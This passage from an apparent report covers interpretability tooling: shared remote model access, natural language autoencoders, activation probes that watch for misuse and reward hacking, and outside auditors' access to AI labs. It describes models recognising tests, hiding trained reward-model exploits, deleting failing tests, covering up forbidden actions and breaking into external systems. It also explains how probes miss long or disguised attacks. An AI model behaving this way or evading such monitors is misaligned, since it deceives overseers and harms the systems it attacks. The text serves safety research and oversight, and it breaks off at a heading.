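An earlier system, Petals, shared models by spreading their layers over volunteers' machines. To change an activation, a Petals user has to download it, edit it and send it back before the model can continue. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but that NDIF was much faster at patching.

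### What sharing a loaded model saves

The team timed the patching of 32 prompts on NDIF and on a cluster machine with four H100s.

| | Cluster machine | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B: getting the model ready | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Llama-3.1 8B: patching | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama-3.1 70B: getting the model ready | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Llama-3.1 70B: patching | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

All the time saved comes from not having to load the model. Patching was slower on NDIF, both in this test and with eight older models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A researcher who already had the cluster machine and kept the 70B model loaded would have spent less total time than on NDIF after about 114 batches.

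The larger saving is in GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the 70B model takes up 141 GB, so each private copy occupies at least two H100s, even while its user is writing code or reading results. Twenty researchers with their own copies would need forty H100s, which would cost $157 an hour at the rental price in the Gemma Scope calculations, compared with about $8 for one shared copy.

### Queues, gradients and other people's code

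Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also simulated up to 100 people using Llama-3.1 8B at once. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server ran a separate pass for each request. vLLM-Lens avoids this by handling different requests in one batch, which the NDIF team also planned to do.

Long jobs make other users wait longer. nnsight lets a user combine many passes into a session, which the server treats as one request. The team's examples include training a small set of extra weights for the 70B model. A session keeps intermediate results on the server and lets the user queue only once, but a ten-minute session takes as much server time as 600 one-second requests.

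Researchers can also compute gradients remotely. The backward pass needs stored activations, so a long prompt can use far more memory than in ordinary inference. If several users share a batch, the server also has to keep their gradients separate.

The hardest problem is running strangers' code safely. Anthropic's Garcon let researchers run any code, so each researcher needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF originally accepted only a graph of known operations, which it could run without letting one user's changes affect the next user's experiment. The current server runs submitted Python code directly. According to NDIF's documentation for version 0.1.3 of the server, published in November 2026, trusted code runs in the same process as the model. Untrusted code runs in a fresh process for each request only if the operator has chosen that setup, and NDIF warns that this is "process separation,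 not a security boundary".

The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so the risk is to the cluster and to other people's work. The default settings are meant for private servers. According to the documentation, operators should set up authentication before giving others access.

### Funding, hardware and use

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant for NDIF. HigherGov's record of the award, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that the grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and that the government had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The grant also pays for developing nnsight and for a national training programme.

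The service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. As of June 2026, NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one node with eight H200s and six nodes with four A40s each. The A40 is an older GPU with 48 GB of memory. Renting eight H200s for four years at the price used in the Kimi calculations would cost about $1.3 million, or a seventh of the grant.

The home page marks Llama-3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama-3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". "Warm" presumably means the server has to load the model first. The two warm models could hardly run on the H200 node together, because even at one byte per parameter their weights would fill 1,076 GB of its 1,130 GB of memory.

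By NDIF's count, more than 110 published papers have used the service or nnsight. It's unclear how many needed the shared computers, because nnsight also runs on a researcher's own hardware. NDIF's Discord forum has over 1,200 members. People who don't write code can run experiments in a web application called Workbench.

Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use the computers. Anyone else can install the server software on their own GPUs.

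### The European pilot

A team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did this in 2025. Its pilot, *eDIF*, ran from 12 May to 25 June on eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The team chose 16 researchers from seven countries out of 29 applicants.

GPT-2 small ran on one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on two, and a 70-billion-parameter version on five. The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so GPT-2 small, whose weights take up about half a gigabyte, occupied a whole 48 GB GPU. Participants mostly used the two smaller models. One of these runs on a laptop and the other on a single good GPU, so the pilot is better evidence of demand for convenience than for large models.

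Activation patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods. Participants liked being able to run experiments without their own hardware, and they rated the service 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use. About half estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. These proportions are consistent with only six respondents, and the team acknowledges that few participants gave feedback.

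Participants' major complaints included slow data transfer, as some downloads of activations took up to 30 minutes. They asked for compressed results and for ways to run several steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest activations and then training a probe on them. The server also froze at times, and models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed. Despite these problems, use grew to more than 700 requests a day by late June.

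The team also tried to run the service on a university supercomputer with AMD GPUs. Moving the model code from Nvidia's software to AMD's took only small changes. The cluster's rules caused more trouble. They banned the Docker containers that NDIF relies on and gave each job a fixed time limit, which is a problem for a shared model that has to stay loaded between requests.

### What the service cannot supply

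NDIF's listed models are old by the standards of late 2026. Kimi K3 is too large for the H200 node. Kimi K2 Thinking would probably fit, but it would have to alternate with the other large models.

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at scale is also infeasible. Running 3 billion tokens through Llama-3.1 405B, as many as Goodfire ran through Kimi, would occupy the H200 node for nearly nine days at the efficiency assumed in the Gemma Scope calculations, and nobody else could use it during that time. The node would need about 230 days to supply all the compute used for the first Gemma Scope.

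A small SAE might be feasible if 20 million activations, the number Koriagin and colleagues used for smaller models, were enough. For the 70B model, that many activations would occupy 328 GB, which would take an hour and a half to download at 60 MB per second. Participants in the European pilot would have preferred to train on the server, but it had no built-in support for this.

### Running the same interface over closed models

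None of this helps with Claude or GPT models, whose owners would have to run the service themselves or trust someone else with the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could run such a service while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to consider it. Garcon gave Anthropic's own staff similar access in 2021, so the basic engineering is possible. No company appears to have taken up the suggestion, since all the models NDIF lists are open-weight and its FAQ still describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes.

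Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposed that neutral organisations could host closed models for companies worried about theft. A limit on downloads would make stealing the weights slow and easy to notice. Researchers could do their analysis on the server and take away only small results.

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. If downloads were capped at 10 GB a day across all users, a thief would need 200 days to copy the weights, or 50 days after compressing them to half a byte per parameter. The same cap would let researchers download activations from one layer for about 700 conversations of 1,000 tokens each a day, assuming the model had the same width as Kimi K2 Thinking. Downloading the 20 million activations needed to train a small SAE would take them nearly a month, so the host would have to let them train it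 on the server.

Even with a download limit, nnsight gives each user an outline of the model's parts and their shapes, which would reveal the kind of information Anthropic withheld when it kept Claude 3 Sonnet's size secret. A closed developer could also hardly let outsiders' Python run beside its weights behind a barrier that NDIF itself doesn't consider a security boundary. It could instead offer a small set of operations, such as reading one layer or adding a vector. That would be enough for many probes and steering experiments, but researchers could no longer write interventions that the developer hadn't anticipated.

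## Natural language autoencoders and live monitors inside the labs

A developer's own staff face none of these restrictions and can read and change any activation in their models. In 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published detailed accounts of two uses of this access. Anthropic's auditors translate activations into English to find out why a model behaved oddly, and both companies have developed probes that check live traffic for misuse. The translation takes far more compute than a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The probes take almost none, but they have to run inside the software that serves the model.

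### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE with a written explanation in place of the list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an NLA from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the activation reconstructor, estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, because its output has to be an activation from that layer.

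In the version for open models, each round of training has four steps:

1. The original model reads a text, and the software takes its activation *h* at the chosen layer.
2. The verbalizer writes several different explanations of *h*.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation into an activation *ĥ*.
4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for explanations with a smaller error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from the same errors by ordinary regression.

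The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the text it writes. In an SAE, a slight change to the encoder slightly changes the reconstructed activation, so the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. A verbalizer's text is made of discrete words, so it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Reinforcement learning can still train it because it needs only a score for each finished explanation.

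The reward doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

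After training on summaries, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, although the models and layers differ too much for a close comparison.

### From disks to copies of the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on two nodes of eight H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. That would cost about $2,260 at the rental price used for Gemma Scope, not including the earlier training on summaries.

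Most of the resources go to training two large models while a third supplies the activations, and storage needs are minor. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter for the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's state. At that rate the verbalizer needs 432 GB, and the reconstructor needs 288 GB if it has two thirds of Gemma's layers. The total of 720 GB exceeds the 640 GB on one node, which would explain why the team used two nodes.

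By the same arithmetic, an NLA for a trillion-parameter model would need about 27 TB of GPU memory. That would take at least 190 H200s, which would cost around $21,000 a day to rent. Running Kimi K2 Thinking takes eight. Goodfire's compressed activations from Kimi take up 33 TB, but they are stored on disks that cost $615 a month. Training only a small set of added weights would reduce the memory needed, though perhaps also the quality of the explanations.

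Running a trained NLA also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and they rule out running an NLA on every token while a model is training, so auditors have to choose which tokens to explain.

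### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. On five tests with known answers, the explanations generally became more informative during training, but some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6 on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The tests don't show that NLAs beat simpler tools, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five.

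The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release is better evidence that natural language autoencoders are useful. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the autoencoder's explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the reply began and before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

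In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it instead of the calculator's result. The team confirmed this with attribution graphs, which showed features for "ends with 91" already active on the original question.

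Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 normally completes a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned this rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. This made Opus complete the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

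### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model may behave better in a safety test than in real use if it recognises the test. Auditors can check the model's written reasoning for signs of recognition, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 explanations included a statement that the model was in an evaluation.

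Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The model never mentioned any suspicion in the destructive-actions test. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

Checking 50 tokens per transcript gives 50 chances of a false alarm, so the comparison with real conversations matters. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as test-aware. The low rate in real conversations makes that many false alarms unlikely. The measure also changed as expected when the team rewrote test prompts to be more realistic or steered the model towards recognising a test.

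Sampling can also cause misses. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 put its suspicion of a test in writing more often than the NLA detected it. The suspicion took up a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed it. Even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so more compute would only partly solve the problem.

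### An auditing game and its limits

Anthropic also used NLAs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide this. An AI agent then had to work out the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

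When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained a fake research paper describing the errors, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA is therefore mainly useful when the cause isn't in the data or nobody knows what to search for.

An NLA trained near the middle of the model produced explanations that mentioned reward models, but one trained two thirds of the way up did not. Each extra layer requires training another pair of language models for an NLA, whereas an SAE project can cover many layers with one pass through the model.

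The most serious fault is that explanations contain false statements. Given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA's explanation included a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true statements were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Auditors can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so its output could also include plausible inferences that were never in the activation. The team therefore backs up important findings with other methods.

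### Screening training transcripts with SAE features

Auditors have to find a suspicious transcript before they can explain it, and companies now produce far too many transcripts to read. Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

Anthropic used SAE features to screen training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, the developer's report on its abilities and safety tests, has a chapter on this work. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the chapter, describes an automated pipeline that flagged transcripts in which a feature's activation reached its 99th percentile. Relevant features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The guilt feature became active when the model could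 not delete some files and proposed emptying them instead.

If the percentile refers to transcripts, each feature flags 1% of them. In a set of 481 million, that would be about 4.8 million flags per feature, so such a filter needs a second stage, probably another model that reads the flagged transcripts.

The filter also depends on the SAE still matching the model. Anthropic trained this SAE on a snapshot of the model from partway through the final stages of training, and according to the summary, a feature's effects can change as that training continues. The SAE may also be too small to contain every relevant feature, even though its feature numbers run to at least 1,655,515.

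The same summary reports a possible warning sign: over the five steps before a destructive action, readings for positive emotions rose and those for negative emotions fell. Steering towards positive emotions also made destructive actions more common, so the readings seem to reflect part of the cause. A monitor that detected the rise early enough could pause the model before it acted.

### Why a live probe has to run in the serving path

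A monitor that stops harmful answers has to run while the model is writing, and the server overwrites activations almost immediately. Anyone who wants to probe them later must either save them all or run the model again. For a model with Kimi K2 Thinking's width, saving one layer's activations takes 14 kB per token. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day would fill 14 PB in that time, nearly two thirds of what DeepMind stored for all of the first Gemma Scope. Running the model again avoids the storage but repeats the step that takes the most compute.

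A probe inside the server uses activations that the model has already computed. The table estimates the extra arithmetic per token for a model with Kimi's 61 layers, width of 7,168 and 32 billion active parameters.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Relative to the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 14,000 | 0.00002% |
| Linear probe on all 61 layers | 870,000 | 0.001% |
| Separate classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 13% |
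| SAE encoder with 1.66 million features | 24 billion | 37% |
| NLA explanation of every token | 32 trillion | 500 times |

An SAE can take more compute to run than a small language model. If the monitor uses only a hundred features, it can skip the rest of the encoder and needs 1.4 million operations per token. Skipping features doesn't work for a top-k SAE, which has to compute every feature to find the largest ones.

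A probe takes so little arithmetic that the main burden of running one is engineering. A commercial service has to read the model's activations on every request, as vLLM-Lens and Goodfire's changes to SGLang did for research, and act on the probe's score before sending more of the answer.

### Misuse probes for Gemini and Claude

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini.

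| Error rate | Simple linear probe | DeepMind's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 48% | 42% | 21% |

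The simple probe averages the scores of all the tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack supplies about 0.01% of those scores, so the probe nearly always misses it. Using the highest score instead causes false alarms, because a harmless prompt of that length is likely to contain at least one high-scoring token. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. DeepMind's chosen probe averages the scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest average, and it flagged only 1.2% of those prompts.

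DeepMind trained this probe only on short prompts. Training another kind of probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error but cost 22 times as much. In a model as wide as Kimi, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 14 GB, so a training set of such prompts doesn't fit in the chips' memory and has to be moved in and out during training.

For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk so that researchers can try many probe designs without running Gemini again. Anthropic's team recommends generating activations during training instead. Kramár and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's probes reading many layers, since saving activations from all of them would take far more storage.

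The chosen probe costs over 10,000 times less than classification with a language model, but used alone it would raise too many false alarms. If 100 prompts in a million were attacks, then at the table's rates for short prompts, the probe would catch 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. DeepMind therefore tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash (an appendix says 3%), the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

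Anthropic built a similar system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a small language model that screened every conversation and passed about a tenth of them to a larger one. The small model accounted for 77% of the system's cost because it ran on every conversation. They replaced the small model with a linear probe and combined the larger model's score with a probe's score in the second stage.

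The final system used one-fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers had added 23% to the compute needed to serve Claude, and the single large classifier added about 1.5 times as much, or roughly 35%. If these percentages carry over between models, the final system adds about 1%. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% with the earlier version. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no single method that got detailed answers to all the target questions.

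### Probes for reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by deleting a test that its code fails. Goodfire looked for it in Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents and found it in 50–96% of runs. Goodfire's definition is broad and includes cases where a model reasons about hidden tests or copies a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem itself.

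Goodfire subtracted average activations on simple code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanies this behaviour. The texts that most strongly activated the direction included a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general and not just a pattern in code. Probes caught some cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, so independent tests would be valuable.

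An academic group has published precise figures for a much smaller model. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B and trained probes to recognise cheating while the model writes. Their best monitor scored a cheating attempt higher than an honest one at the same problem 99.7% of the time. This monitor also uses simple features of the finished code, so its accuracy doesn't come from activations alone.

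The monitor added 8 milliseconds, or about 0.013 milliseconds per token over the longest turn the experiment allowed, 600 tokens. Jiang and colleagues measured this with one request at a time, so the overhead could be higher on a busy server that mixes many requests. Their probes were also faster and more accurate than running the model again and asking it whether it had answered truthfully.

The training labels made a large difference. Probes trained only on successful cheating often scored failed attempts lower than honest work. A company would want to catch failed attempts too, since a model that tries to cheat and fails may succeed next time.

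*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a similar monitor built on SAE features. Signs of cheating often appeared in the activations before the output, which would give a live monitor time to intervene. However, the experiments used a single benchmark, and the timing differed between models.

Developers can also use a probe to penalise cheating during training, but the model may learn to hide the signal the probe detects instead of behaving honestly. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the probes stayed accurate. This is encouraging, but the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model writing short programs, and a frontier model may be better at evading a probe.

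### What the companies disclose

Lindsey announced a change in Anthropic's interpretability priorities on 3 December 2026, and gave the growing need for such monitors as one reason. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research.

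Part of Lindsey's argument is that reading what models write has limits. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Demand for investigations has also grown because Claude models have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that explaining such incidents often depends on what was going on inside the model at the time.

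OpenAI has disclosed much less about its ability to do this. It trained the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, so it could collect activations from a frontier model by 2024. But its 51-page report on the July 2026 incident, in which agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, discussed monitoring of the agents' written reasoning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the report and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI said that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. OpenAI may have tools for reading activations, but the report gave no sign that it used them in this case.

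Google DeepMind has published more about its engineering than OpenAI, including how it stores activations from Gemini and trains probes on them. Its interpretability team has also turned to more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But Kramár and colleagues tested only Gemini probes that read the user's prompt, and left probes for the model's own answers to future work. Such a probe can detect a person asking for help with an attack, but it would not detect a model that starts to cheat halfway through a task.

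## What outside assessors could inspect at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Outside assessors who want to check the results of a company's own auditors depend on what the company agrees to show them. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Companies usually withhold this text from customers or show them only a summary.

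A chain of thought is still output, so assessors can read it without hooks into the model's internals, but it reveals only what the model puts into words. Later in the year, OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations deeper access, but the published terms mention reading a model's internals for only one of them, Goodfire.

### Six days on site after the Hugging Face incident

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and gives an unusually full account of their access.

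Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI several times supplied more at their request.

For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in their drafts that the set had gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. To test whether the larger set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity.

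Computing limits also affected the work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged five million, the whole set had 6.5 billion, and one pass through it would take nearly three hours at the 40 million tokens per minute that OpenAI first allowed. OpenAI later raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the time to 16 minutes. The team used about $400,000 in free API credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts.

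Sol made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, and METR could not rule out that Sol misled the investigators in its analysis.

### The model that nobody could query

The other 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). METR confirms that the investigators could not query it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. Henry searched both OpenAI's report and METR's 91 pages for any mention of activations or interpretability and found none.

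Without access to the model, the investigators couldn't do even simple black-box experiments, such as changing an instruction to see whether the behaviour changed. The agreement also excluded some questions that METR had previously proposed for such investigations. One was whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is hard to answer without running the model. Another was how the behaviour arose in training, which would probably take training data and earlier versions of the model to answer.

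The servers had overwritten the original activations long before the investigators arrived. But anyone with HPIM's weights could recompute most of them by running the model on the existing transcripts. At the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking, 6.5 billion tokens would take about 1,030 GPU-hours, or $4,800 on H200s. The run could cost more than that, because HPIM may be much larger than Kimi and long contexts slow a model down. Even at ten times the price, it would have cost about an eighth as much as the API credits.

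OpenAI had an obvious reason to block access to a model that had just taken part in an attack. But having the model only read finished transcripts is much safer than normal use, because it writes nothing and has no tools. The investigators would also have needed probes or a natural language autoencoder trained for HPIM, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it had any. Nobody had permission to run the model, and the tools for interpreting its activations may not have existed, so compute was not the main obstacle.

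OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the raw chains of thought. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used HPIM. METR took no payment and stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

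### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. As Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

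OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Neither phrase specifies whether evaluators may read activations. Anthropic's staff have used natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, so access equal to theirs should include such tools. At OpenAI, it would depend on which employees' access the evaluators are given, since interpretability researchers can read activations but sales staff presumably can't.

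Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators should have access equivalent to an employee's. They had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo points out that tests at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks from a company's procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every internal use of a model.

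The companies and the evaluators then began to set out terms for outside assessment. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. It warned that this might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

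### Four assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer under agreed rules on access and publication. OpenAI's rules provide for a secure on-site environment, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a period for fixing problems before publication.

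The table draws on the assessors' own announcements and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A dash marks a point that these sources do not specify.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How can OpenAI monitor, debug and align training runs? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
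| Duration | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | – | Checkpoints from that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| Compute | From OpenAI | – | Within agreed limits | From OpenAI |
| Access to internals | None described | Yes, through Goodfire's own platform | None described | None described |
| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Findings as the work progresses | – | One report on released models, with redactions |

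A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in training. An assessor who can load a checkpoint into software with hooks can read every activation in it, but one who can only prompt it has black-box access, even if nobody else outside the company has used the model. METR's terms refer to "sampling" checkpoints, which suggests prompt-only access.

Black-box access to a series of checkpoints is still valuable. If a behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and common in the next, METR can search the training records between them for the cause. It can also see transcripts from training and tests, and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a further assessment in which METR would test the monitors.

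Apollo has a team of six and will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. The company could detect the reasoning behind it.

Activations would matter most for the last claim, because a model may not write its plans down. OpenAI has promised Apollo "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which could in principle include hooks, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention activations.

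Transluce will review the tests OpenAI runs on its own models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and some of the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can also run some of its own tools and tests. It may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

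Outside assessors may be at a particular disadvantage if they can see only text. In August, Transluce reported that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to. The effect was small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. Activations might still reveal it, as they revealed unspoken awareness of tests when Anthropic's auditors looked for it.

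### Goodfire's different role

Goodfire is the only one of the four that OpenAI describes as analysing model internals. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use its platform at OpenAI to help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire had already built software for collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, though OpenAI's models and servers will differ from the open ones it used then.

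The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

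Contract work can still make models safer. If Goodfire finds a faulty reward during training, OpenAI can fix it before the model learns to exploit it, which may do more good than a critical report months later. But this arrangement gives the public less independent evidence than an assessment designed to test the company's claims.

Goodfire's role also shows that OpenAI is willing in principle to let outsiders analyse its models' internals, so confidentiality can't be an absolute bar for the other three. They may not have asked for such access, may not have needed it for their questions, or may have been refused. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined, so its report could show which explanation applies to Transluce.

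### The dispute over employee-level access

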